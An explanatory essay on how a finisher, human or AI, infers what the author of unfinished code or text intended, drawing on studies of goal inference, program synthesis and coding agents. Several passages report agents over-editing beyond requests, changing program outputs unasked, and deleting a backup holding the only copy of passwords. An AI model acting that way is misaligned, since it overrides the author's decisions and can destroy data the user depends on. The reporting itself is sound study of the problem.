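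How long the person has been working also matters. If Alice has collected two apples in a few minutes, she probably wants apples. If she has collected two in a very long time, she can't want them much. When Shah and colleagues' method overestimated how long she had been acting, it still learned what to avoid, but it got worse at learning what she wanted done. Similarly, if the author wrote `total_by_month` this morning, they probably still plan to write the code that calls it. If it has sat unused for two years while they worked on the rest of the file, they may have lost interest in monthly totals.

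The method is a long way from practical use. Shah and colleagues told the robot in advance exactly how its tiny world worked and which features of it might matter. They also point out that people care about things they never arranged, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, which the method would miss. And preferences inferred from the present state mostly favour leaving it alone, whereas people usually give instructions to change something. The researchers had the robot add the two together, using a weight they had tuned. An assistant told to "finish this" faces the same conflict without a tuned weight to resolve it.

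### How well relatives do

Knowing the author personally ought to help. The best evidence on how much it helps comes from medicine, where a relative or friend, called a surrogate, often has to decide for a patient who is too ill to choose. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. Doctors and courts normally turn to the patient's best interests only when nobody knows what that choice would have been.

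David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies of substituted judgment in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). In these studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates separately answered questions about treatment in hypothetical situations. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

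That is a poor result for people who often know the patient very well, since random guessing would get half of all yes-or-no questions right. It is a reason to doubt a colleague who is sure what the expense script's author meant by "large", though it doesn't predict how well finishers will do, because they have a piece of the author's own work on the subject.

### How well AI systems do

In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a goal becomes clear as an activity unfolds. They joined recordings of short actions, such as opening a bottle or putting on a jacket, into about 15,000 artificial episodes. Each episode had one of eight goals, such as a morning routine. Their system saw the beginning of an episode and had to infer its goal and predict what came next.

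| Share of episode observed | Goal correct | Exact next action correct |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 67.2% | 44.0% |
| One half | 77.5% | 38.6% |
| Three quarters | 81.4% | 52.1% |

Guessing would get the goal right 12.5% of the time, so most of the improvement over chance came from the first quarter. The exact next action was much harder to predict, because someone with a given goal can do several sensible things next. At the halfway point, the system succeeded 93.8% of the time when the researchers let it name five candidates and accepted any action from the rest of the episode. This suggests that whoever finishes a fragment will find it easier to work out what it still needs than to write the author's next line.

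Real fragments are probably harder to interpret. The researchers gave the system correct labels for the actions it had seen. When it relied instead on software that recognised actions correctly 82% of the time, its accuracy in identifying goals at the halfway point fell to 67.3%. Even with correct labels, accuracy fell to 53.9% in episodes that combined familiar elements with goals in ways it hadn't seen in training. Unfinished work often combines familiar parts in new ways too.

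In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave small open-weight language models planning puzzles and asked them to work out which goals an imaginary person had left unstated. The models saw the person's stated goals and the plan the person expected a robot to follow, which was based on false beliefs about the starting situation. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it included every hidden goal and nothing extra.

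Across five kinds of puzzle, Google's Gemma-4-26B found all of the person's hidden goals in 8% to 32% of cases, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did so in 15% to 56%. They were better at finding some of the goals. In puzzles about satellites, for example, Qwen found 55% of the hidden goals but got the complete set only 15% of the time. Both models also added goals the person didn't have. None of the models asked a question unless the researchers told it to. Asking helped Gemma a great deal with stacking blocks, raising its score from 18% to 55%, but Qwen did slightly worse on some puzzles. Another language model played the person and sometimes gave wrong answers.

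The strongest models of late 2026 would presumably score higher. But someone who gives an assistant an unfinished script also has several goals, and may not want a completion that meets most of them but adds one they never had.

Another approach has a language model carry out the Bayesian calculation explicitly. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model proposes a short list of things the person might want or believe, drops the unlikely ones and estimates each probability that Bayes' rule needs. If the answer is still uncertain, the system includes more of the person's possible beliefs or more of their earlier actions. Nobody has to write the list of goals by hand, and the method did better than earlier ones on several benchmarks. However, it reports only the most likely answer. For the expense script, it would report "monthly totals" and omit the other reading, which had a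 probability of 0.27.

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system designed to infer people's motives from ordinary computer use. It looks for connections between things a person did at different times and in different programs. The researchers contrast the observation that someone uses the writing tool Overleaf with the deeper claim that she likes it because it makes her feel like a serious academic. People rated the system's conclusions much deeper than those of an earlier system (1.17 compared with −0.37, on a scale from −3 to +3). The researchers say this didn't sacrifice accuracy, though the average accuracy rating was somewhat lower (1.30 compared with 1.72). I would expect lower accuracy if claims about motives go further beyond the evidence than claims about behaviour.

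Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, went further and inferred people's long-term life goals. Their system monitored 14 people's screens for a week, and the participants rated the inferred goals 1.25 on average for accuracy on the same scale. But the system also used descriptions that the participants had written of themselves, so the accuracy can't all be credited to the screenshots. It's also hard to know how strictly people judge a plausible, sympathetic account of their own goals.

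### When several goals fit equally well

Bayes' rule has another form that shows what the evidence contributes. For two possible goals, A and B:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{fragment})}{P(B \mid \text{fragment})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{fragment} \mid A)}{P(\text{fragment} \mid B)}$$

If the fragment is equally likely under both goals, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If the author had stopped before writing `total_by_month`, a reader would have only the prior to go on, however carefully they studied `load_expenses` and `parse_date`. In the mazes, people likewise gave A and B similar ratings while the dot was on a path that was the shortest way to both.

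More skill helps when there is evidence that a weaker assistant would miss. A better assistant might notice how the author named things, remember a similar script in another folder, or think of a goal that wasn't on the list. It might also have better priors because it knows more about what offices do with expense reports. But a good prior only reflects what most authors want, and this author may be unusual.

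Sometimes a fragment doesn't show which part of a result the person wanted. In Shah and colleagues' world with the batteries, Alice had put a battery in the train. She would have done this whether she wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries, so their method couldn't distinguish the two wishes and attributed both to her. The robot's behaviour happened to suit her, but the mistake might have mattered if there had been a box of fresh batteries and no train.

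Goals also serve other goals, and the same action can fit many of them. Sapkota and colleagues give the example of someone planning to move to another city. That person might want a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong. The researchers argue that more data or better models can't always settle which goal the person has. In the expense script, even if we knew that "large" meant single items, the author might be trying to reduce waste or preparing for an audit. Both purposes call for the same comparison with the limit, but an auditor would also want to know about the rows with no amount.

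A finisher can sometimes tell which of the two readings the author intended by finding an input on which they give different results and checking whether anything in the project shows which result the author expects. Otherwise it has to ask the author or decide whether a posterior probability such as 0.73 is high enough to act on.

Asking has a limit too, because the author may not have decided. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that people often discover what they want only by working on it, and they cite research in which people left out objectives that they later recognised as important. Someone who typed "flag large expenses" may never have considered whether they meant single items or monthly totals. If so, they hadn't yet meant either, and 0.73 is at best the probability that they will choose monthly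 totals when somebody shows them both options.

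## How programs are completed from partial code

A program's author can state some of what they want in a form that a computer can check. This is usually a test, a short piece of code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the author expects. If the author of the expense script had left one good test for `flag_large`, nobody would need to estimate the probability that "large" means monthly totals. Methods for completing partial programs differ in what they accept as evidence of intent and in how they choose when several programs fit that evidence.

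### Filling holes the author has marked

*The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2009) describes a language for *sketching*, in which programmers write the structure of a program and type `??` in place of details they would rather not work out. They also supply a *specification*, which can be a set of tests or a simpler program that gives the right answers. A *synthesiser*, a program that writes programs, then searches for values to replace each `??`. In the smallest example, the sketch computes `t = x * ??`, the specification requires `t` to equal `x + x`, and the synthesiser fills in 2.

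In general, the synthesiser has to make this statement true:

$$\exists c\;\; \forall x\;\; Q(x, c)$$

Here *x* is an input, *c* stands for the values in the holes, and *Q(x, c)* is true when the completed program works correctly on that input. So there must be values for the holes that make the program correct for every input.

Reasoning about every input at once is hard, so the synthesiser keeps a small set of inputs and adds to it as it goes:

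1. Put one random input in the set.
2. Find values for the holes that work for every input in the set.
3. Check the resulting program against all possible inputs, up to some maximum size. If it passes, stop.
4. If it fails, add the input that broke it, the *counterexample*, to the set and go back to step 2.

This often works quickly, because a program that handles a few well-chosen inputs correctly usually handles the rest. Each counterexample also adds a case that the earlier inputs didn't cover.

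Suppose the expense script's author had written `flag_large` as a sketch. In the notation below, borrowed from Solar-Lezama's language, the synthesiser must choose one of the options between the bars. `each_expense` lists the individual amounts.

```
def flag_large(expenses, limit):
    amounts = {| each_expense(expenses) | total_by_month(expenses) |}
    return [name for name, amount in amounts
            if amount {| > | >= |} limit]
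```

There are four ways to fill the two holes. Suppose the author also wrote a rule that the function must flag something exactly when some month's total exceeds the limit. With a limit of 500, the search might go like this:

| Round | Input added to the set | Program tried | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One laptop for 620 | Single expenses, `>` | Fails when forty small purchases in a month total 900 |
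| 2 | The forty purchases | Monthly totals, `>=` | Fails when a month totals exactly 500 |
| 3 | The month of exactly 500 | Monthly totals, `>` | Finds no counterexample |

The synthesiser found the right program mainly because the author's rule excluded the others. Writing that rule required first deciding what "large" meant. The real script has only the comment "flag large expenses", which the synthesiser can't check programs against, so all four would pass and it would return whichever it tried first.

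An advantage of sketching over the Bayesian calculation for the script is that it can show the author when an option is missing. If the author's rule had been to flag whatever exceeds the department's average, none of the four programs would satisfy it and the search would fail. Solar-Lezama admits that programmers do forget options, and that it can be hard to work out why a sketch has no solution.

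The synthesiser also can't revise anything outside the holes, so it would never touch `load_expenses`, where the author marked nothing as open. An ordinary fragment has no such marks, so the finisher has to judge whether the single `limit` is a decision or a gap.

The guarantee has limits too. In one of Solar-Lezama's examples, a laptop took less than a minute to complete a program that reverses a list, but it checked the program only on lists of up to three items.

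### Choosing among programs that fit the examples

Most people can't write a specification, but they can show what they want. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) studied Excel help forums and found that users mostly explained a task by giving example inputs and outputs.

One user wanted to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from untidy lines of text. An expert suggested taking the twelve characters after the first closing bracket, which failed on a line without a bracket. The expert then looked for the first hyphen, which failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third program looked for three characters, a hyphen, three more characters, another hyphen and four more characters, and the user was happy with it.

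Gulwani points out that the expert could just as well have required digits, or codes that begin with 865. All three versions might give the same results on the user's current spreadsheet. But if the user later added a code beginning with 425, the version that requires 865 would miss it.

Gulwani built a system to replace the expert, and it became Excel's Flash Fill feature. The system finds programs that fit the user's examples and uses a ranking to choose among them. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* describes a ranking that Microsoft's researchers trained on known tasks. Across 175 benchmark tasks, this ranking cut the average number of examples users had to give from 4.17 to 1.48, and one example was enough for 74% of the tasks.

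The system needed fewer examples because it assumed that a new user wants the sort of program that earlier users wanted, so the ranking works as a prior. Suppose the expense script's author gave one example, a lunch costing 12 that the script shouldn't flag when the limit is 500. Both readings of "large" would fit that example, and the ranking alone would decide between them.

### Finding an input that separates two readings

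Gulwani's system can also ask the user for the right output when an input has several interpretations. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) builds its whole search around such questions. The method finds a program that fits the examples so far, then looks for a second program that also fits them and an input on which the two give different outputs. An *oracle*, meaning anything that can supply the correct output, provides the output for that input, and the result becomes a new example. The search ends when no other program that fits the examples would give a different output from the current one on any input. Jha and colleagues used the method to work out what deliberately obscured programs do. In that case the obscured program can be the oracle, because running it gives the correct output.

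An input of this kind is a *distinguishing case*, an input or situation on which two readings of the author's intent give different results. For the expense script, two March expenses of 60 with a limit of 100 will do:

| Meaning of "large" | What the function compares with 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single items | 60 and 60 | Flags nothing |
| Monthly totals | 120 | Flags March |

A synthesiser needs a specification that a program can violate before it can find a counterexample. To find and use a distinguishing case, an input on which two candidate programs give different outputs, it needs only the two programs and some way to learn which output is right. The project may already contain the answer, for instance in an old report that lists March as over the limit. If it doesn't, the author can answer "should this flag March?" more easily than "what do you mean by large?"

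The answer only helps the finisher choose among readings they have already thought of. If the department's average expense is 60, an author who meant "above average" by "large" would also want nothing flagged here. A finisher who heard "nothing" might wrongly conclude that "large" meant single items above the limit.

Sometimes two readings give the same result on every realistic input. In an office that buys one thing a month, both readings of "large" would raise a flag in the same months. Choosing between them makes little difference until the office starts buying more, and by then the author may have forgotten that anyone made a choice.

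### What language models take as evidence

Unlike these searches, language models use the words in the comment and in names like `total_by_month`, because they have learned from enormous amounts of code and ordinary text how people use such words.

The basic method is to continue from left to right. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each token given all the earlier ones:

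$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A model working this way has only the text before the gap as evidence about the author. If the author had put the `flag_large` stub at the top of the file, above `total_by_month`, the model would write the function without the best clue to its meaning.

Mohammad Bavarian and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to fill gaps in text in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022). They cut training documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moved the middle to the last position and added markers to show where each part belonged. The model still reads from left to right, but it learns to write the middle after seeing both sides of the gap. This training did little or no harm to the models' ordinary left-to-right writing. It also let code editors use the text after the cursor,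 including any later code that calls the unfinished function, as evidence of what belongs in the gap.

Both methods treat the file as complete except for one missing piece and ignore how it was written. Tools that predict the next edit use the author's recent actions. According to Pike, the Tab feature of the code editor Cursor uses recent edits, copied text, nearby formatting, common code patterns and outstanding warnings from a linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes. If the author of the script had copied the name `total_by_month` and then clicked inside the stub, those actions would be strong evidence for monthly totals, but the file would not record them. Recent actions can also mislead, because someone who has just made the same change in three places may have left the fourth alone on purpose.

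Coding agents can use all of this and search for more in the rest of the project, its documentation and its history. They can also run the project's tests. An agent that writes a function, sees a test fail and tries again follows roughly the same loop as the sketching synthesiser. But the tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, whereas the synthesiser checks every input up to its maximum size. Unlike the synthesiser, the agent can also edit the tests.

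### How well agents follow a project's conventions

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of files such as AGENTS.md, found at least one rule in 98.2% of the projects' instructions. The most common subject was code conventions and quality, which had rules in 74.4% of the projects' instructions. Some of these rules leave more to the agent's judgment than others. The sample file in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) requires one way of importing code and forbids another, which a program could check. It also asks for a certain programming style "where possible", so an agent has to decide where that style applies.

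*Do They Do as They Are Told?* checked 2,053 such instructions against changes that agents had made in real projects. Agents complied 59.8% of the time on average, but few instructions had a compliance rate close to that. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change and 37.3% in none. Some of this split is due to limited data, since half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes. But among instructions with at least five, 86% were still followed either always or never. Seeing an agent follow one convention is therefore little reason to expect it to follow the next. The percentages are rough because an AI model wrote the programs that checked compliance, and only about 71% of those in a manually reviewed sample checked the right thing.

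Agents do no better when they have to find the rules themselves. Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contributor guidelines of 12 projects into 823 rules that a program could check. They gave agents 500 tasks, told them where the guidelines were and asked them to look there before starting. The agents tried to open the guidelines in only 28.9% of runs and broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. When the researchers put the rules in a file beside the code, nearly all the agents read it, but compliance rose by only about nine percentage points. Most of the four models tested were cheaper ones, so the best agents of late 2026 may do better.

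The agents followed about 84% of the rules on programming style, even when they hadn't read them, but at most 21% of the rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI. They probably did well on style because most projects have similar style rules, so a model's general habits are usually right. Those habits don't help with rules specific to one project. For example, Django, a toolkit for building websites, requires an issue number in the message that describes each change, while Flask, a similar toolkit, forbids one.

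Many conventions aren't written down, so the finisher has to infer them from the code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, with an example from Jinja, a program that fills in templates for web pages. Jinja has functions that take a list and return a single value. Two of them, `first` and `random`, return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty, which suggests that all such functions should. But `sum` returns zero and `join` returns empty text, so the system narrows the rule to functions that pick one item out of a list and checks again, much as the sketching loop does with programs.

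The system also counts `min` and `max` as one piece of evidence, because both rely on the same code. By this standard, the expense script offers only weak evidence that the author wants every function to silently drop awkward data, because only `load_expenses` does so.

He et al. tested three small models on 121 tasks. Without extra guidance, the models followed 43% to 52% of the applicable conventions that the task description didn't mention. With the system's list of conventions, they followed 50% to 61%.

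### Edits nobody asked for

A model finishing someone's code can also go wrong by changing parts the author wanted left alone. To measure this in *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) introduced one or two tiny faults into each of 400 short working programs, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and new ways of handling missing numbers. Both repairs passed the same tests.

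Zhu, Lim and Kan classified 530 working repairs from five leading models that had changed far more than necessary. A repair could belong to several categories:

| Unrequested change | Share of these repairs |
|---|---|
| Added general checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solved the task again by another route | 63.2% |
| Changed the program's outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features such as charts or reports | 23.6% |
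| Added backup resources or fixed data | 3.2% |

An author can easily notice and delete a new chart. Changing existing outputs is worse because other parts of the project may rely on them.

Adding an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible" cut the excess changes by about a third and raised the share of repairs that worked by 2.3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the models they tested treat existing code as something to improve on by default, and that the instruction led them to treat it "as evidence to preserve".

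Results from larger projects are more favourable to agents. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examines 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, most of them on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real programming tasks. On that benchmark, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer did for the same task. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, both of which many authors would welcome.

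Goel and colleagues checked which of the remaining code was needed by undoing each block of changes separately and rerunning the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this measure, 11% of the agents' code was unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'. A stricter check also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's version. On that check, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers, but it favours developers almost by definition, so the comparison doesn't settle who over-edits more.

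Of the unneeded code that the researchers could test, 89% changed what the program did, for instance by hiding an error that the old version would have reported. The agents wrote most of the unneeded code while writing the fix itself, and hardly any was left over from debugging, so a tool that only cleans up temporary files wouldn't remove much. When the researchers asked the models to justify each block of their own changes and drop any they couldn't, the models found only about a third of the unneeded code.

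Code counts as "unneeded" here if no test depends on it, though an author may still want it. The expense script has no tests, so every line of a completed `flag_large` would count as unneeded.

An addition can also break the work. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a single agent solved a task in the astronomy package Astropy with a 24-line change. When several agents reviewed one another's plans for the task, one asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. Nobody had requested support for that, but the group added it along with another unrequested change, and their 32-line version failed the tests. The question was reasonable, but the agents could have raised it without writing the code.

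Agents sometimes act outside the task they were given. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder. In one scenario, three out of four agents deleted a backup file that held the only copy of some passwords. The researchers also compared instructions that were identical except for a paragraph setting out what the agent was allowed to do. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios without that paragraph and in none with it. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that behaves well when the limits are spelled out may only be matching its actions to that text, and may be poor at inferring limits without it.

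Some conversations don't contain a request for changes. The guidelines for judging agents in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) include the line "A critique is not a work order." If the author asks why `load_expenses` drops rows with no amount, they want an explanation. If the agent rewrites the function in reply, the author doesn't get to decide whether anything was wrong.

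### What a specification leaves out

A specification rules programs out, and usually many are left. Suppose the author confirms the March case and the assistant saves it as a test. This function would pass:

```python
def flag_large(expenses, limit):
    return ["March"] if limit == 100 else []
```

A completed program can pass the existing tests and still be one that nobody would want. A few more tests would eliminate it, but the remaining programs would still differ in ways the author cares about and never thought to test. Solar-Lezama lists speed and readability among the things that sketching didn't yet handle, and both matter to an author who has to maintain the result.

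Two of He and colleagues' cases show that completions can pass every test and still fall short. In Jinja, an agent added an option to a function, wrote tests for it and updated its documentation. The work passed all 171 checks, but the agent didn't record the change in the project's changelog, which the contributor guide requires. In Tiktoken, a program that splits text into tokens, the existing code repairs certain malformed characters before processing them, and a comment explains why. An agent added a second way of processing text but left out the repair. The new code passed all 18 checks but would presumably have failed on text containing those malformed characters.

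The Jinja omission takes a minute to fix. The Tiktoken omission is more serious because the author had decided how the program should treat such text and had written the reason beside the code. Someone following the author's intent would have applied that decision to the new code, even though no test required it. Human maintainers care about things that tests miss. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

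The same can happen to the expense script even if the assistant interprets "large" correctly. Suppose the tests cover the March case, a month exactly at the limit and an empty list, and the assistant writes a correct function that returns the names of the months over the limit. If the author wanted the script to help a manager talk to whoever had overspent, a list that reads "March" is nearly useless, because the manager needs to know who made which purchases that month. The author might not think to ask for those details until they see the list.

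## What to do with mistakes in the fragment

Methods for completing a program mostly assume that the part already written is right. A sketching synthesiser fills in the holes and changes nothing else, and an agent that infers a project's conventions from its code can also copy its bad practices. But people often hand over work that isn't right yet, so whoever finishes it has to decide what to do about what looks wrong.

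Something odd in a fragment may be a choice, a response to a constraint the finisher can't see, or an error. The expense script's author may drop rows with no amount because those rows add nothing to a total, because another program that reads the results crashes on blanks, or because the author copied the line from an old script without thinking. A finisher should keep a choice, work within a constraint and get an error fixed, but the code looks the same in all three cases. Asking whether the author had an easy alternative helps, and infants may do the same when they decide whether to copy an adult's odd way of switching on a lamp, but often the finisher still can't tell.

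An assistant that finds an oddity in the fragment can carry it forward, correct it silently, or leave it alone and report it. Carrying it forward is right when the oddity was the author's choice or the result of a constraint. If it is an error, carrying it forward spreads it to new places and makes it look deliberate, because people who see the same thing done twice tend to assume somebody meant it.

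Silently correcting a mistake gives the best result when the assistant is right about both the error and the fix. If it's wrong about either, the author doesn't know there is anything to check. Agents also tend to see faults too readily. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tested five models on 200 tasks in which the reported problem no longer existed, and the models proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the problem first helped, but it also led them to do nothing when an earlier fix had solved only part of the problem.

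Reporting avoids both dangers, but it takes up the author's time and leaves the error in place until the author acts.

### Why a model may continue a fault

A language model's basic training teaches it to predict the text likely to come next, whether or not that text is correct. If more careless code tends to follow careless code in the training data, a careless beginning makes a careless continuation more likely. The model may also have memorised the mistake itself. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) points out that a project's history contains both the faulty version of a line and its later correction. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now a very old model, reproduced a project's original mistake when completing its code.

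*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models wrote the buggy version of a line more often than the corrected one, even though their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes. The bias was strongest when the training data contained only the buggy version. Yet one measure based on the models' probabilities consistently favoured the correct version, so a model that writes the buggy line may still have learned something about the correct one.

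### Completing code that contains a potential bug

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how well the models of the time completed programs with faulty beginnings. They made a small edit to the beginning of a correct program. If the original ending no longer produced a working program, they called the edit a *potential bug*. It is only potential because a different ending might still work.

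One example is a function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. It should add each deposit to the balance, but the edited version subtracts it. Checking for a balance below zero, the usual next step, now gives the wrong answer for deposits of 1 and 2. Checking for a balance above zero would work, because the edit reverses the balance's sign.

The researchers built two sets of tests:

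- For the first, they took introductory programming problems and replaced an operator in the solution with its opposite, such as plus with minus. They kept the 1,896 cases in which the altered program failed a test, and cut each program off somewhere after the change.
- For the second, they paired a programmer's rejected entry in a coding contest with the same person's accepted one and cut both in half. They kept pairs whose first halves differed by no more than 20 characters, and checked that the rejected first half still failed when joined to the accepted second half.

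They also tried three repairs. The table shows how often completions by CodeGen-2B-mono, the best of the four models in the main comparison, passed the tests.

| Method | Simple problems, clean start | Simple problems, faulty start | Contest problems, clean start | Contest problems, faulty start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as usual | 54.9% | 3.1% | 37.8% | 4.3% |
| Discard the partial solution and start again | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
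| Rewrite the most suspicious line, then continue | 49.6% | 24.9% | 37.0% | 7.2% |
| Continue, then run a separate repair model | 27.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% | 4.7% |

The models did worse when given a faulty beginning than when given none. The size of the drop is partly due to the design, because Dinh and colleagues kept only faults that made the original ending fail, so a model that wrote that ending was bound to fail too. Most often, the models carried on as though the fault weren't there. The researchers found completions like this in 90% of the instances. So the models were mainly writing sensible endings for the program the author should have written, not imitating bad code.

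The repairs helped with faulty code but did some damage to clean code. To find suspicious lines, the system looked for tokens much less probable than those the model would have chosen. This detects unusual code, so deliberately strange code looks like a mistake. When the researchers let the system rewrite contest code on slight suspicion, success on clean beginnings fell to 14.6%. A much more cautious setting kept it at 37.0% and worked just as well on faulty beginnings.

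### Whether current models still do it

Unlike the 2023 models, which could only continue text, current agents can run the code and comment on it, and newer evidence suggests they copy faults much less.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave leading agents the same task beside secure code and beside insecure code. Every agent wrote less secure code beside the insecure code, but on average security was only 3.4% lower than when the agents worked with no neighbouring code. Flaws that couldn't occur in the new task made little difference, so the agents seem to have copied particular flaws rather than become careless in general.

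*SoK* (2025) found even less copying. Showing six models short pieces of insecure code raised the rate of security flaws by 1.0% to 5.5%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Without any insecure example, about 45% of the code had such flaws. These experiments measured security, while Dinh and colleagues measured whether programs worked, so comparing the figures doesn't show exactly how much models have improved.

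The November 2026 study also found that agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing code's style. An author who asks an assistant to match their style presumably doesn't want their security holes copied, so the assistant should apply the request only to style. In the study, warning the agents about the existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

When the researchers asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, they attributed the flawed choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases, though an explanation given afterwards may not be the real cause. Because agents can often recognise a fault they have just copied, a finisher should review the fragment and its own addition as a separate step.

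Agents also have trouble anticipating problems that nobody has mentioned. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) gave them ordinary tasks, then ran tests taken from later fixes to the same projects. The agents completed the stated task in 60.7% of cases on average, but all of them did worse at avoiding the defects that people later had to fix.

### A minimum that starts at zero

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec works through an example of the choice between these policies. A user asks the model to add types, which are labels for the kind of value each variable holds, to a function called `find_minimum`. The function rejects an empty list, sets the minimum to 0, and then replaces it whenever it finds a smaller number. It correctly returns −2 for a list of −2 and 5, but for 3 and 5 it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

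If another program will use the output directly, the model should add the types and leave the bug without comment. OpenAI counts fixing the bug by starting the search at infinity as a violation. In a chat, the model should also leave the bug, but point it out and suggest a fix in case the author wanted the smallest number in the list.

If the numbers are bank balances, the author might have wanted a function that returns 0 for an account that was never overdrawn. But the function rejects an empty list, which it wouldn't need to do if 0 were an acceptable answer, so this is probably a bug. Still, the request was only for types, and a developer may be running thousands of files through the model on the understanding that no program's behaviour will change. The drawback of leaving the behaviour unchanged is that if the output goes straight to another program, nobody learns about the bug.

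OpenAI has since revised the document, so the example may not reflect its current wording. But the chat half of the example fits the October 2026 version as Mowshowitz describes it, because the user still makes the decision.

### When new parts depend on the faulty one

The reasoning carries over only partly from transforming code to finishing it. Suppose the author of `find_minimum` asks an assistant to write a missing function that checks whether a customer can afford anything on a price list:

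```python
def can_afford_something(prices, budget):
    return find_minimum(prices) <= budget
```

With prices of 620 and 700 and a budget of 500, the answer should be no, but `find_minimum` returns 0, so the result is yes. Adding types doesn't make a program worse, but here the assistant would be delivering a new function that gives wrong answers, even though the new line itself has no mistake.

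The assistant could fix `find_minimum`, but other code may rely on its current behavior. For example, a chart elsewhere in the project might use it to start an axis at zero. It is usually better to leave `find_minimum` alone and have the new function call Python's built-in `min`, which returns the smallest value in a list. The assistant should still tell the author about the fault, because the program now has two ways of finding a minimum that disagree.

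Compensating for a fault is riskier than bypassing it. In the bank balance example, a finisher could make the function work by checking for a balance above zero, and that completion would pass Dinh and colleagues' tests. But if the author later notices the wrong sign and corrects it, the finisher's check will start giving wrong answers.

If the finisher can't deliver a working part without fixing the fault, it should make the smallest correction that works, keep it separate from the rest, and report it. If nobody will read a report, it can put a comment in the code it adds, or make the new function stop with an error instead of returning an unreliable answer.

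### The dropped rows and the dates

In the expense script, `load_expenses` drops rows with no amount before `flag_large` receives the list, so `flag_large` can't recover them. If the assistant keeps this behaviour without mentioning it, nobody will check those expenses, and the output won't show that they existed.

Silently correcting the mistake could do more immediate harm. If `load_expenses` kept the rows but left their amounts empty, `total_by_month` would crash with an error when it tried to add an empty value to a number. The author would see a failure in a function that had been working and wouldn't know that somebody had changed a different one.

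So the assistant should leave `load_expenses` alone and tell the author what the function does. If the project includes the expense file, the assistant can also count the skipped rows. "This skips 14 of your 380 rows" is much more useful than a general warning about missing data. If the count is zero, the problem can wait.

The day-month-year format in `parse_date` is a different case because much of the world writes dates that way. It's a mistake only if the office writes its dates another way, so new code should normally follow it without comment.

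The author would also find out quickly if the order were wrong. Suppose the file actually puts the month first. The script would misread 03/04/2026 as 3 April instead of 4 March, with no warning. But it would also try to read 03/25/2026 as the third day of month 25, and Python's ordinary date tools reject that with an error. Only 144 of the 365 days in a year have a day number of 12 or less, so the chance that ten random dates would all get through is

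$$\left(\frac{144}{365}\right)^{10} \approx 0.00009,$$

or less than 1 in 10,000. The dropped rows have no such alarm, however many there are.

The assistant should look more carefully if the script has moved to a new office. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested four models on adapting code to a new setting. The models often missed and repeated errors that came from the new setting, apparently because they relied too much on whether the code looked right on its own. A model that didn't check how the script's new owner writes dates would find nothing wrong with `parse_date`.

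### Errors in reports and stories

An assistant finishing a report may find an error it can't safely correct. Suppose the author wants a conclusion for a report that says spending rose by 40%, from 50,000 to 60,000. That is a rise of 20%, but if the second figure should have been 70,000, then 40% was right, and silently changing it to 20% would add a second error. Repeating 40% in the conclusion would put a doubtful number where most people will read it. The assistant can instead write that spending rose and tell the author that the figures don't match.

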